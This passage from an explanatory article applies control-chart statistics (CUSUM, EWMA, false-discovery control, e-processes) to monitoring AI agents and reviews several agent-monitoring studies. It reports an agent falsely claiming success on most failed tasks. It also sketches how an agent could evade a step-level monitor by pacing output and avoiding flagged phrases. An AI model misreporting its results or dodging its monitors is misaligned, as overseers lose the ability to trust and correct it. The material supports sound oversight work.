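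Such failures are relevant to an old dispute among statisticians. Textbooks often describe each plotted point as a test of the hypothesis that the process is in control, with α as the risk of wrongly rejecting it. W. Edwards Deming, the American statistician who taught Shewhart's methods in post-war Japan, thought this was a serious mistake, and Wheeler agrees.

They argue that a hypothesis test needs a model of the data that is true when nothing is wrong. A real process is never perfectly stable, and its future conditions are not a random sample from any population, so there is no exact α to calculate. On this view, the figure of 370 applies only to an imaginary process. Wheeler treats three-sigma limits as a practical rule for deciding when a search for causes is likely to be worthwhile, whatever the shape of the data.

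William Woodall took a middle position in a 2000 article on controversies about control charts. When a team studies past data to learn how a process behaves, the chart is for exploration, and Deming is right that a formal test would be out of place. Once the team has fixed the limits and is adding new points, the chart works very much like a repeated test. Without a model, nobody can calculate whether one chart will detect a given change sooner than another. Michel Baudin, a manufacturing consultant, says more bluntly in his blog post *True And False Alarms in Quality Control* (2024) that the chart behaves like a test.

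For agents, Deming and Wheeler are right that nobody should treat the calculated rate as a forecast. Shared outages, skewed durations and a short baseline can each change it severalfold. But a team still needs an estimate to choose how many charts to maintain, which rules to switch on and how many people to assign to the alarms. It is sensible to use the formula for the initial design and then replace the calculated rate with a measured one. Han and Qu recommend testing the monitor exactly as deployed on data known to contain no change, and publishing the raw number of alarms. A team can approximate this by running its monitor on several months of old logs in which later investigation found no serious problem.

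### Many charts at once

Suppose a company has 200 charts, each with one point a day, and nothing has changed in any of them. The expected number of false alarms is 200 × 0.0027 = 0.54 a day, or roughly one every two days. If the charts are independent, the chance of at least one on a given day is 1 − 0.9973²⁰⁰, or 42%. With all four Western Electric rules switched on, the expected number rises to about 2.2 a day.

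Charts of the same agents are rarely independent, because the agents share a model and tools. This doesn't change the expected number of false alarms, but it makes them come in clusters. A harmless fluctuation in server load might trigger a dozen charts on the same morning, which would look much more convincing than a single alarm.

Statisticians have two main ways to correct for multiple tests. The older one controls the family-wise error rate, which is the chance of at least one false alarm across all the tests. The Bonferroni correction does this by dividing the permitted chance by the number of tests. Keeping the daily chance at 5% across 200 charts means setting α = 0.05/200 = 0.00025 for each chart, which puts its limits at 3.66 standard errors.

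The correction makes every chart less sensitive. With the corrected limits, the payments chart in the earlier example has a 74% chance of detecting a doubled failure rate on the first day, down from 87%. The company must also decide what counts as a set, since a 5% chance of a false alarm each day still means one about every twenty days. If it wants only a 5% chance over a year, the limits must widen to almost five standard errors, and the chance of detecting the doubled failure rate on the first day falls to 39%.

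The other correction controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. Benjamini and Hochberg published the standard procedure in 1995. For each chart, the team calculates a p-value, the probability that an unchanged process would produce a point at least that extreme. It sorts the 200 p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest *k* for which the *k*th p-value is below *qk*/200, where *q* is the false discovery rate the team will accept. It then flags the *k* charts with the smallest p-values.

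With *q* = 10%, a single alarm on a quiet day needs a p-value below 0.0005, which is stricter than three-sigma limits. If a bad update affects many charts at once and the procedure flags 20, the threshold for all of them rises to 0.01, which is more lenient than three-sigma limits. The method therefore suits a company that expects several real changes at a time. It doesn't guarantee a limit on the number of false alarms, and 40 alarms may include four false ones.

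It also doesn't control which alarms are false. If 36 of 40 alarms reflect real changes in formatting, the four false alarms could all concern payments, and the company would still meet its 10% target. A moderate rise in payment failures may also miss the threshold on a day when no other chart shows anything unusual. Neither correction, in its usual form, accounts for how much harm each chart is meant to prevent.

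A team can detect serious errors sooner by allowing more false alarms on the charts that track them and fewer on the rest. Suppose the team accepts one false alarm a week across the 200 charts, ten of which track serious errors. If every chart has the same limits, those limits must be set at 3.4 standard errors. The team could instead set the ten serious charts at 2.5 standard errors and the other 190 at 3.9, for the same weekly total. The payments chart would then have a 93% chance of detecting the doubled failure rate on the first day. Most false alarms would come from the ten serious charts, where people have the best reason to check.

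### Five drift detectors on unchanged data

Singh (2026), in the ICLR workshop paper *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, measured false alarms from drift-detection software that companies already use to monitor machine-learning systems. This software compares new data with a reference set and raises an alarm if they differ. On each of 30 simulated days, Singh drew a random batch from census records of about 30,000 people, each with 14 features such as age. Every batch came from the reference data, so every alarm was false. Singh varied the batch size from 50 to 500 and repeated each setting five times.

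Of the five detectors, the population stability index (PSI) divides a feature's values into ten bins and measures how much the share of records in each bin has changed. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares the whole distribution of one feature in the old and new records. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) and least-squares density difference (LSDD) compare all the features together. Adversarial validation trains a classifier to distinguish new records from old ones and raises an alarm if the classifier succeeds too often. In a second experiment, Singh gradually raised the ages in the new data over ten days and measured the share of those days on which each detector raised an alarm.

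| Detector | False-alarm days in 30, batches of 50 | False-alarm days in 30, batches of 200 | Drift days detected, 5-year shift | Drift days detected, 20-year shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI | 30.0 | 1.6 | 40% | 84% |
| KS | 0.4 | 0.2 | 30% | 90% |
| LSDD | 0.6 | 0.2 | 8% | 74% |
| MMD | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial validation | 3.0 | 0.4 | 0% | 46% |

PSI raised an alarm every day with batches of 50, and on 29 days in 30 with batches of 100. The cause is its fixed threshold of 0.2, an industry convention that ignores sample size. Even when nothing has changed, PSI with ten bins averages roughly 9 divided by the batch size. For a batch of 50 that is 0.18, so chance alone will often push at least one of 14 features over the threshold. The false alarms stopped once batches reached 300. A team that applied the same threshold to every kind of task an agent does would get most of its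 false alarms from the rarest kinds, where daily batches are smallest.

MMD had almost no false alarms, but it missed every shift, even one of 20 years. With its default settings, a change in one of 14 features was too small a part of the overall comparison to be detected. A team that chose its detector only by false-alarm rate would have picked MMD, the worst in the study, so a low rate is no evidence that a monitor works.

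Singh also concludes that a Bonferroni correction substantially reduces false alarms but lowers sensitivity. Both effects are expected in theory, but the study's results do not show either one. The false-alarm counts are identical with and without the correction at every batch size, and Singh gives no detection rates for the corrected versions. The uncorrected counts are also surprisingly low. A single test at the 5% level should raise a false alarm on about 1.5 days in 30, and 14 independent tests on about 15, yet the KS test averaged 0.4 or fewer. The software may have applied a correction in both versions.

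### When real problems are rare

A monitor's precision depends on how common real problems are, so it can fall as a process improves. Baudin gives the example of a factory that plots 1,000 parts a day. At first it gets 100 true alarms a day and 2.7 false ones, a ratio of 37 to 1. Engineers remove the causes they find, and after a year there are only 5 true alarms a day but still 2.7 false ones, a ratio of less than 2 to 1. The chart has become less credible because engineers fixed the problems it helped them find. Baudin argues that the chart's limits should depend on how well the process already performs.

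Consequential errors by AI agents may be far rarer than that. Suppose one trajectory in 10,000 contains such an error, and a monitor has 90% recall and a false-alarm rate of 1% per trajectory. Out of a million trajectories, 100 contain an error and the monitor flags 90 of them. It also flags 1% of the other 999,900, which is 9,999 false alarms. Its precision is

90 / (90 + 9,999) = 0.9%.

An investigator would read about 111 false alarms for every real error. Better recall would hardly help, since a monitor that caught all 100 errors would still have a precision of only 1%. Raising precision to 50% would require cutting the false-alarm rate to about 0.009%, or one in 11,000 normal trajectories.

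Companies often add a second monitor to check what the first one flags. If the second monitor also has 90% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate, and its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first, then 81 real errors and 100 false alarms remain, and precision rises to 45%. But two language models often wrongly flag the same trajectories for the same reason. If the second monitor repeats half of the first one's false alarms, about 5,000 remain and precision stays below 2%.

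### Alarm overload as a cause of misses

On 24 July 1994, an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, injured 26 people. Lightning had disrupted the plant that morning, and a valve was stuck shut while the control system showed it as open. Liquid built up over several hours until a pipe broke and released about 20 tonnes of flammable hydrocarbons. Investigators from Britain's Health and Safety Executive found that the two operators had received 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every two or three seconds. They criticised the number of alarms and how poorly the system prioritised them. The displays also gave the operators no clear overview of what was happening.

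Each of those alarms may have been correct, in that a measurement had crossed its limit, but nobody could read them all in time to work out where the liquid was going. Too many alarms can therefore make people miss problems, even if every alarm is true. Does and colleagues warn of a slower effect: too many false alarms can lead people to ignore a monitor altogether.

The process industries responded with numerical guidance. In 1999 EEMUA, a British association of industrial equipment users, published a guide to alarm systems, EEMUA 191. Under this guide, an average of one alarm every ten minutes per operator is very likely to be acceptable, one every two minutes is probably too demanding, and more than one a minute is very likely unacceptable. The International Society of Automation published a standard, ISA-18.2, in 2009. ISA-18.2 sets similar targets of about 150 alarms a day per operator,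 with a manageable maximum of 300. It counts more than ten alarms in ten minutes as a flood and suggests giving only about 5% of alarms the highest priority.

These limits apply to operators who can often respond by opening a valve. Reading an agent's trajectory may take much longer, so the acceptable number of alarms is probably lower. At 100,000 trajectories a day, the monitor with 0.9% precision would raise about 1,009 alarms a day. One investigator working an eight-hour shift would have about 29 seconds for each alarm.

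### Setting the threshold from capacity and cost

Most monitors give each trajectory a score and raise an alarm above some threshold, so the team can choose how many alarms it gets. Suppose the scores of fault-free and faulty trajectories both follow normal distributions with the same spread, far enough apart that a 1% false-alarm rate gives 90% recall. The monitor scores 100,000 trajectories a day, ten of which contain a consequential error, and the investigators have time to read 100 alarms a day. If the monitor raises more than that, they read 100 at random.

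| False-alarm rate per trajectory | False alarms a day | Errors flagged a day | Precision | Errors read a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 9.0 | 0.9% | 0.9 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 7.0 | 6.5% | 6.5 |
| 0.01% | 10 | 4.6 | 31% | 4.6 |

The threshold with the best recall leads investigators to the fewest errors, because most of the errors it flags are among the 900 or so alarms that nobody opens. Raising the threshold lowers recall from 90% to 70% but increases the number of errors that people read from fewer than one a day to more than six. The strictest threshold has the best precision but leaves most of the investigators' time unused. A simple rule is to set the threshold so that the expected number of alarms matches what people can read, or to sort the day's trajectories by score and read from the top. Errors that differ in severity need separate allowances, since in a single ranking by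 suspicion, a hundred doubtful summaries could keep investigators from reaching a possible deletion.

Capacity is also a choice, and the cost of each mistake shows whether it is the right one. Reading a trajectory is worthwhile if the probability that it contains an error is higher than

cost of reading it / loss that reading it would prevent.

The threshold should depend on the probability that a trajectory right at the threshold is an error, which is lower than the precision of all the alarms together. In the three rows of the table, this probability is about 0.07%, 1% and 9%. If a review costs $5 and catching an error saves $500, the break-even probability is 1%, so the threshold in the middle row is about right. If catching an error saves $50,000, even the loosest threshold is worthwhile. Reading all 1,009 alarms would then cost about $5,000 a day and prevent losses of $450,000, so the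 company should hire more investigators instead of raising the threshold. A monitor can therefore be worth using even if its precision is below 1%.

That calculation assumes that people who have just read a hundred false alarms will still recognise the real error. A company can test this by planting trajectories with known errors among the alarms and counting how many its investigators find.

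## Adding up weak evidence over time

A Shewhart chart compares each new point with its limits and doesn't use earlier points. This is enough to catch an outage. But when the ticket agent's failure rate rises from 10% to 12%, the p-chart takes about 27 days to signal, because most daily counts are only slightly higher than usual. Charts with memory add up these counts, which together are good evidence of a change long before the p-chart signals.

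### The CUSUM

The British statistician E. S. Page introduced the cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, in 1954. Let *S*(*t*) be the distance of observation *t* above its usual value. The chart keeps a running total *W*, which starts at zero and follows the rule

*W*(*t*) = max(0, *W*(*t*−1) + *S*(*t*) − *k*).

It signals when *W* reaches a threshold *h*. Subtracting *k* each time pulls the total down while nothing has changed. The "max" stops the total from falling below zero, so a long good spell can't offset evidence of a later problem. A second total with the signs reversed detects falls.

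The usual choice of *k* is half the smallest shift worth detecting. Suppose the team wants to detect a rise from 20 failed tickets a day to 24. A day with 22 failures is about equally likely at either rate, so it favours neither. With *k* = 2, the total rises after days with more than 22 failures, which are evidence for the new rate, and falls after days with fewer, which are evidence for the old. For normal data with standard deviation σ and a shift of size *D*, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio (how many times likelier an observation is after the shift than before it) is *D*/σ² × (*S* − *D*/2). With *k* = *D*/2, the CUSUM is therefore a running total of these logarithms, apart from the constant factor *D*/σ².

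Here are six days of invented data, with *k* = 2 and *h* = 20.

| Day | Failed tickets | *S* (failures above 20) | *S* − 2 | *W* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | −1 | −3 | 0 |
| 2 | 27 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 21 | 1 | −1 | 4 |
| 4 | 29 | 9 | 7 | 11 |
| 5 | 26 | 6 | 4 | 15 |
| 6 | 31 | 11 | 9 | 24 |

No day reaches the 33 failures needed for the p-chart to signal, but the CUSUM signals on day 6. The CUSUM total was last at zero on day 1, which suggests the change happened around day 2, so the team should start by checking whatever it edited or updated around then.

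At this threshold, the CUSUM raises a false alarm about once a year if the agent hasn't changed, roughly as often as the p-chart's upper limit does. If the true rate rises to 12%, the CUSUM takes about ten days on average to flag the change, compared with 27 for the p-chart.

The advantage is larger when the two charts' false-alarm rates match exactly and the data are normal. David Siegmund's approximation gives the average run length of a one-sided CUSUM as

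ARL ≈ (e^(−2*db*) + 2*db* − 1) / (2*d*²),

where *d* is the true shift minus *k*, *b* is *h* + 1.166, and everything is in standard errors. With *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 4.77, an unchanged process gives about 740 points between false alarms in each direction, or 370 for a chart that monitors both. That is the same as for three-sigma limits.

| True shift, in standard errors | Shewhart chart, points to signal | CUSUM, points to signal |
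|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarm) | 370 | 370 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 35 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 |

For a shift of three standard errors the Shewhart chart is slightly faster, at 2 points against about 2.5.

A CUSUM also adds up any error in its baseline. If the ticket agent's normal count is 21 a day but the team has set the baseline at 20, false alarms will come about every three months instead of once a year. A larger *k* protects against this and is also how a team builds an indifference region into the chart.

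### Moving averages that fade

The exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA, uses the same idea in a form that is easier to read. Each new value is a blend of today's observation *x*(*t*) and yesterday's average:

*Z*(*t*) = λ*x*(*t*) + (1 − λ)*Z*(*t*−1).

With λ = 0.1, today's count has a weight of 10%, yesterday's 9%, the day before's 8.1%, and so on. The standard deviation of *Z* settles at √(λ/(2 − λ)) times that of a single observation, or 0.23 times here. For the ticket agent, limits set 2.8 of these smaller standard deviations either side of the mean are about 17.3 and 22.7 failures a day. They give a false alarm roughly every 500 points and detect a shift of one standard error in about ten points, much like the CUSUM.

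An engineer can read the EWMA directly as the recent failure rate, whereas a CUSUM total of 15 means little by itself. But the EWMA has no floor at zero, so if it is near its lower limit when the agent gets worse, it has to rise all the way to its upper limit before it can signal.

### The time between rare events

When errors happen about once a day or less, daily counts are mostly zeros and ones, so a team can chart the time between errors instead. If deletions of customer data average one a day and are independent, the gaps between them follow an exponential distribution with a mean of one day. Only about one gap in 740 would last 6.6 days or longer by chance, so a gap that long is a signal of improvement, which a chart of daily counts could never give.

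A single gap between deletions is nearly useless for detecting deterioration. The matching lower limit is two minutes, and two deletions would rarely come that close together even if the rate doubled, so the team has to combine the evidence from many gaps. Each deletion is twice as likely at two deletions a day as at one, while a day with no deletions is *e* times (about 2.7 times) less likely. To detect a doubling from one a day to two, the team takes natural logarithms of these ratios, adding 0.69 (the logarithm of 2) to the total at every deletion and subtracting 1 for every day that passes. Again, the total never falls below zero.

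With a threshold of 4.26, this chart gives a false alarm about every 273 days, the same as the chart of daily deletions with its limit at four. It detects a doubling in about 9 days, while the daily chart takes 19. By then the agents will still have deleted customers' data about 18 times, 9 more than at the old rate. Most of the gain comes from adding up evidence over time, and a CUSUM of the daily counts would be nearly as quick. But the gap version doesn't require anyone to choose a time period, and it can signal at the moment of a deletion.

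These times grow in proportion to the usual gap between deletions. If deletions happen once a month, the same chart takes nine months to detect a doubling in their rate and gives a false alarm every 23 years. Few teams need false alarms to be that rare, and a team that accepts one about every two years could cut the delay to about four months.

### An alarm inside one trajectory

The observations in a CUSUM can also be the steps of a single trajectory. A failing agent may repeat a click, try another menu, wait longer than usual and write that something isn't working. Successful agents do these things too, but less persistently.

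*CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati et al., 2026) describes a monitor built on this principle and tested in August 2026 on agents that operate a desktop computer. The agent attempted 361 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark in which a program checks the final state of the computer. It used the model Qwen 3.7-plus in three roles: checking whether the task was feasible, making a plan, and carrying it out in up to 100 steps. It fully solved 290 tasks, and its average score was 82.9, above the human reference of 72.4.

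The agent claimed success in 64 of the 71 failures, and in 61 of those claims it mentioned no obstacle. In six others it ran out of steps, and a content filter stopped the last one. The agent had a tool for declaring failure but never used it in about 9,100 model calls, while a much weaker agent with 7 billion parameters declared failure 142 times on the same tasks. The stronger agent's claims of success were least reliable on long trajectories. They were right 88% of the time when made within the first ten steps, but only 41% of the time after more than fifty.

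#### How CURA adds up the signals

CURA uses only what the surrounding software can record, and it makes no language-model calls of its own. At each step it computes six signals:

- how often the agent's written reasoning over the last ten steps contains phrases such as "not working" or "going in circles", from a list of sixteen patterns fixed beforehand;
- how unusual the step's duration, length and effect on the screen are for that type of action;
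- how far the next screen differs from a prediction;
- the number of output tokens;
- how widely the agent's visits are spread over different screens;
- how much the current screen differs from earlier ones.

CURA standardises each of its six signals by subtracting the signal's usual value and dividing by its usual spread, then reverses the sign where a low value means trouble. The sum of the six, *S*(*t*), goes into the CUSUM recursion with *k* = 0.5. If the signals are independent, *S*(*t*) has a standard deviation of about 2.4, so *k* is only about 0.2 standard deviations, compared with the textbook setting of 0.5 for a shift of one standard error. CURA therefore accumulates very small deviations.

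Run-length formulas can't supply the threshold, because the steps of a trajectory are neither normal nor independent. Kumar and colleagues set it from data:

1. They take only successful trajectories and split them in two.
2. On the first part they work out each signal's usual value and spread and train the model that predicts the next screen. Then they freeze all of these.
3. On the second part they try thresholds, starting with the highest, which raises the fewest alarms. For each one, an exact binomial test checks whether the data rule out a false-alarm rate above the budget, say 10% of successful trajectories.
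4. They stop at the first threshold that fails the test and use the last one that passed.

With 95% confidence, no more than 10% of future successful trajectories will raise an alarm, provided they resemble the earlier ones. The method needs trajectories labelled as successful but no examples of failure, which helps when failures are rare or unfamiliar. OSWorld's checking program provides those labels, but a company may have only the agent's claims of success. Here, 64 of the 331 claimed successes were failures. Treating them as successes would raise the threshold and make the monitor miss more failures.

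#### What it caught

| False-alarm budget | Actual false-alarm rate | Failures caught | Median steps between alarm and end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.4% | 28.2% | 42 |
| 10% | 6.6% | 42.3% | 31 |
| 20% | 15.9% | 60.6% | 19 |

At the 10% budget, the monitor caught 30 of the 71 failures and raised about 19 false alarms, a precision of roughly 61%. That precision depends on the benchmark's failure rate, which is one task in five.

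Failed trajectories were 2.4 times as long as successful ones on average, so a much simpler monitor might do as well as CURA. Kumar and colleagues compared CURA with a CUSUM of token counts alone and with an alarm that goes off after a fixed number of steps, and calibrated all three the same way.

| False-alarm budget | CURA, recall | Token CUSUM, recall | Step limit, recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
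| 10% | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 20% | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.47 |

CURA's figures are slightly lower in this table because they come from repeated splits, with the test trajectories held out from calibration. The two simpler alarms were not tested this way, so the comparison favours them. Even so, the gap at 10% is about five failures out of 71, and at 5% the token count was slightly ahead. A team without time to build six signals would get most of the benefit from counting tokens.

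Kumar and colleagues also tried acting on the alarms. They re-ran 70 of the failed tasks and brought in a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, only when the alarm went off. It went off in 38 tasks, and 23 of the 70 succeeded. Using the stronger model as planner from the start on all 70 also solved 23. Some of these would have succeeded on a second attempt anyway, and the researchers didn't test interventions at random moments, so it isn't clear how much the timing of the alarm contributed. Stopping the agent at each alarm saved 28% of the tokens but reduced the share of tasks solved from 80% to 72%.

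#### What it could not see

CURA caught 61% of failures on tasks that involved several applications, 22% on browser tasks, and none on media-player or document tasks. In the failures it missed, the agent typically took a few ordinary-looking steps, repeated nothing, and confidently reported success. A CUSUM accumulates evidence over successive steps, so a trajectory that ends within ten steps may give it too little evidence to flag the failure.

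In one document-editing task, the agent faithfully followed a plan that contained wrong assumptions about the required style. That run would have scored 0.29. When Kumar and colleagues gave the same agent the right content, it scored 0.99, and nothing in its behaviour distinguished the two runs. To catch this kind of error, a person or another model has to check the plan itself.

All these results come from agents that were not trying to avoid detection. An agent with a reason to hide its failures could pace its output, avoid the listed phrases and finish quickly. Kumar and colleagues recommend never training an agent against its monitor, because the training would teach it to hide its failures in these ways.

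### Tests that stay valid at every step

CURA's calibration uses the highest total reached in each successful trajectory, so it accounts for the repeated checks. Another approach treats monitoring as a series of bets and derives a threshold from mathematics alone.

Imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets after every step that the trajectory will fail. The odds make every bet fair if the trajectory is going to succeed, so in that case the gambler's average wealth stays at $1, whatever the strategy. If the trajectory is going to fail, a good strategy makes money, so growing wealth is evidence of failure.

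Suppose a verifier, a model that scores each step, marks 20% of steps as bad in successful trajectories and 40% in failing ones. For simplicity, assume the marks are independent. A bad mark is twice as likely in a failing trajectory, so it multiplies the wealth by 0.4/0.2 = 2. A good mark multiplies it by 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. The bet is fair when the trajectory is succeeding, because the expected multiplier is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 1. If the first five marks are bad, good, bad, bad and bad, the wealth goes from 1 to 2, 1.5, 3, 6 and 12.

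Jean Ville proved in 1939 that, when the bets are fair, the chance of the wealth *ever* reaching 1/α is at most α. If gamblers stop on reaching $10, their average wealth still can't exceed $1, so at most one in ten can reach $10. A team that accepts false alarms on 10% of successful trajectories can therefore raise an alarm when the wealth reaches 10, which in the example happens at the fifth step. The team can check after every step without knowing how long the trajectory will be.

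Statisticians call a gambler's wealth over a series of fair bets a test martingale. An e-process is slightly more general because it may lie below such a martingale, as if the gambler sometimes accepted worse than fair odds. Ville's inequality gives the same guarantee for both.

The logarithm of the wealth is a sum of evidence, like a CUSUM but without the floor at zero. Because it has no floor, the test can limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, whereas a CUSUM left running long enough will always raise one. But the missing floor also makes the test slow to detect an agent that works well for a long time and then goes wrong. After twenty good marks in a row, the wealth is down to 0.003, and it would take twelve consecutive bad marks to reach 10, compared with four at the start.

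#### E-valuator and a simpler rival

Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, applied this to agents. Their method takes the scores from any verifier and computes

*M*(*t*) = probability of the scores so far if the trajectory fails / probability of the same scores if it succeeds.

No other e-process grows faster on average in failing trajectories, when growth is measured in logarithms. The two probabilities are unknown in practice, so Sadhuka and colleagues train a classifier at each step to estimate the chance of success *g* from the scores so far. If a share π of all trajectories succeed, Bayes' rule gives

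*M*(*t*) = (1 − *g*)/*g* × π/(1 − π).

If an agent usually succeeds 80% of the time, a trajectory whose chance of success has dropped to 50% has *M* = 4. An alarm set at *M* = 10 would go off when the chance of success fell to about 29%.

An estimated ratio is no longer a fair bet, so the threshold of 1/α no longer guarantees control of false alarms. To restore that control, the method records the highest value of *M* in each successful calibration trajectory and picks a threshold near the top of those values, using a binomial calculation much like CURA's. The control holds for any score, even a bad one. Sadhuka and colleagues report more detections and better control of false alarms than with the alternatives they tried, across six datasets and three agents. On one dataset, stopping trajectories early kept up to 90% of the agent's accuracy while using 80% of the tokens.

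Later work suggests that much of the benefit comes from the calibration. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) gave the same verifier scores to E-valuator and a much simpler monitor, which raised an alarm the first time a score fell below a calibrated threshold, without combining scores over time. On mathematical reasoning, E-valuator caught more of the wrong solutions, but only slightly more when both methods offered equally strong guarantees. The simpler monitor raised its alarms earlier, about halfway through a solution.

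On solutions from Mistral-7B, the "anytime" version of E-valuator exceeded its guaranteed false-alarm limit when that limit was set at 5% and at 10%. This was probably because Ville's inequality requires the exact ratio, and the method had only an estimate. The version with the calibrated threshold stayed within its limit.

Adding up evidence helps most when each score is weak and the problem persists. If one step contains a glaring mistake, a good verifier will give it a very low score, and adding up scores only delays the alarm. In both cases, the verifier's quality limits how much the monitor can catch. Schirmer and colleagues found that monitors caught nearly all harmful outputs when the verifier had been trained for that task, but fewer than 80% when they used a general-purpose safety model on conversations from another dataset.

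#### Betting on rules that people can read

A verifier's score doesn't explain what went wrong. In *Learn then Bet*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead learn a short list of readable rules, such as "the agent has repeated an action and the tool call failed". Their search drew on 5,356 simple conditions and produced seven rules. At each step, the method checks which rules fire and uses a bet to accumulate the results.

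On 120 software tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Lite, a small coding agent solved 22 and failed 98. The monitor stopped 29 of the failures and 3 of the successes, saving 34% of the tokens. Of the runs it let continue, 21.6% succeeded, compared with 18.3% of all runs.

The monitor stopped 3 of the 22 successful trajectories (14%), although Chen and colleagues set α at 1%. The two figures are compatible because α limits only the risk from the betting, and they allowed a further 10% for successful trajectories in which the rules fire unusually often. The sample is also very small, and the result is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 35%.

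The test built up evidence slowly because successful trajectories of this weak agent also triggered the rules often. Evidence of failure began to accumulate only when the rules fired on clearly more than 78% of steps. With the published settings, each firing multiplies the wealth by about 1.066. Even if the rules fired at every step, the wealth would take 73 steps to reach 100 and stop the agent. A monitor this slow can save tokens on an agent that runs for up to 500 steps, but it would be no use against a harmful action at step 10.

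### Good rankings, unusable alarms

Researchers often summarise a monitor by how well it ranks trajectories. A common measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen bad trajectory gets a higher score than a randomly chosen good one. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. AUROC is convenient for comparing monitors because it doesn't depend on a threshold, but a monitor must have a threshold to raise alarms.

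When trajectories were scored after they ended, CURA's combined signals had an AUROC of 0.828 and the token count alone had 0.802, a difference that could be chance. CURA's advantage in recall appeared only when the monitors had to raise alarms during the trajectory.

More often, the AUROC makes the monitor look better than it is in practice. Suppose 6% of the harmless cases get the highest scores, followed by all the harmful cases and then the other harmless ones. Each harmful case outranks 94% of the harmless ones, so the AUROC is 0.94. But a team that can tolerate false alarms on at most 5% of harmless cases has to set the threshold above every harmful case's score, so the monitor's recall is zero.

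#### Warnings that come at the end

In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained monitors on finished trajectories to give a risk score after every step. The monitors had to identify the last few steps before a failure. On WebArena, a benchmark of website tasks, their average precision was 0.90, compared with 0.36 for random scores. Average precision is the share of warnings that are correct, averaged while going down the list of steps ranked by risk score.

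Huang and colleagues then set a threshold meant to raise alarms on no more than 10% of successful trajectories. The monitor flagged 28.7% of the failures, but only 0.7% before the final few steps. Its alarms were right 97% of the time, but random alarms would have been right about 92% of the time, because 92% of all WebArena trajectories in the study failed.

This is likely because the monitor had learned to recognise the end of a trajectory. When nearly every trajectory fails, being near the end is a good sign that a trajectory is about to fail, so recognising it gives the monitor a high ranking score. But recognising the end doesn't help the monitor tell a failing trajectory from a successful one that is also almost over.

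Huang and colleagues found that the benchmarks ranked differently on early warning than on average precision. On TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, average precision was only 0.56, but at the same false-alarm budget the monitor flagged 17.8% of failures before the final steps, about 25 times the share on WebArena. On SkillsBench, a set of coding tasks, it flagged 95% of failures, but with less than 2% of the trajectory left on average. A team that wants to intervene therefore needs to know at least the recall at its false-alarm budget and how much time is left after the alarm.

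#### A score of 0.92 and no detections

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, October 2026) reports an even wider gap between AUROC and detection rate. The monitors were probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations instead of its text. They had to predict whether an agent would carry out malicious instructions hidden in its tool results. One probe had an AUROC of 0.92, but at a threshold set for 5% false alarms, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed.

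Part of the gap arises because the AUROC compared single attempts, while false alarms were counted per case. Each case consisted of ten attempts at the same task, and an alarm on any harmless attempt counted as a false alarm for the case. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in ten attempts is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Keeping the rate per case at 5% therefore requires a much higher threshold than a ranking of single attempts would suggest. The same problem occurs when a monitor checks every step of a trajectory but the false-alarm budget is set per trajectory.

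Thresholds set on the calibration data also failed on the test cases. Two other probe-based monitors were meant to give at most 10% false alarms but gave 18.7% and 20.0%. Gao calculates that chance alone would rarely produce such a difference, so the test cases probably differed from the calibration cases. The experiment used one small model and 38 harmful cases, two fewer than Gao had required in advance, so it can't show that such probes fail in general. In two other settings, probes improved recall considerably at low false-alarm rates.

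In one of those settings, Gao retrained a monitor to do well where false alarms are rare. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% budget its recall rose from 78% to 81% and it raised fewer false alarms. Selecting by AUROC would have picked the monitor that performed worse at that budget. A similar attempt at the 5% budget failed, and Gao had already seen the test results, so this example illustrates the problem with selecting by AUROC more than it establishes a reliable way to retrain monitors.

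#### How much data a low budget needs

To certify a false-alarm rate of at most α with confidence 1 − δ, even with the strictest finite threshold, a team needs at least

*n* = log δ / log(1 − α)

independent harmless cases. This is the number at which a true rate of α would almost certainly have produced at least one case above the threshold. For 95% confidence, it is 29 cases for a 10% budget and 59 for a 5% budget. One of Gao's benchmarks had only 23, so the procedure set no threshold and the monitor never raised an alarm. Its false-alarm rate was zero, which on a dashboard might have looked like a success.

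The false-alarm budgets in all these studies are also far too high for a large deployment in which people read the alarms. At CURA's actual rate of 6.6%, a company with 100,000 trajectories a day would get about 6,600 false alarms. Certifying a budget of 0.1%, which suited the investigators in the earlier example, takes about 3,000 successful trajectories, and recall would probably be much lower than 42%. Budgets of 5% or 10% make more sense when the first response is automatic and takes only a few model calls, such as having a stronger model read the last few steps and suggest a correction.

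## Monitoring several variables together

CURA adds its six signals together, so an unusually high value of one can cancel an unusually low value of another. Separate charts for each variable avoid that problem, but they don't detect faults that change the usual relationship between variables while each stays within its own limits.

### A trajectory that two charts accept

Suppose the ticket agent makes 40 tool calls per ticket on average, with a standard deviation of 10, and changes 6 files, with a standard deviation of 2. Bigger tickets need more of both, so the two counts have a correlation of 0.8. (These numbers are invented.)

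One trajectory has 60 tool calls and 10 changed files, and another has 60 tool calls and 2 changed files. In standard deviations from the average, they lie at (2, 2) and (2, −2), inside the three-sigma limits on both charts. The first is probably a big ticket. In the second, the agent made as many tool calls as on a big ticket but changed few files, perhaps because it kept repeating a command that failed. The two standardised counts have a correlation of 0.8, so the difference between them has a standard deviation of only √(2 × (1 − 0.8)), or 0.63. The second trajectory's difference of 4 is therefore more than six standard deviations from the average.

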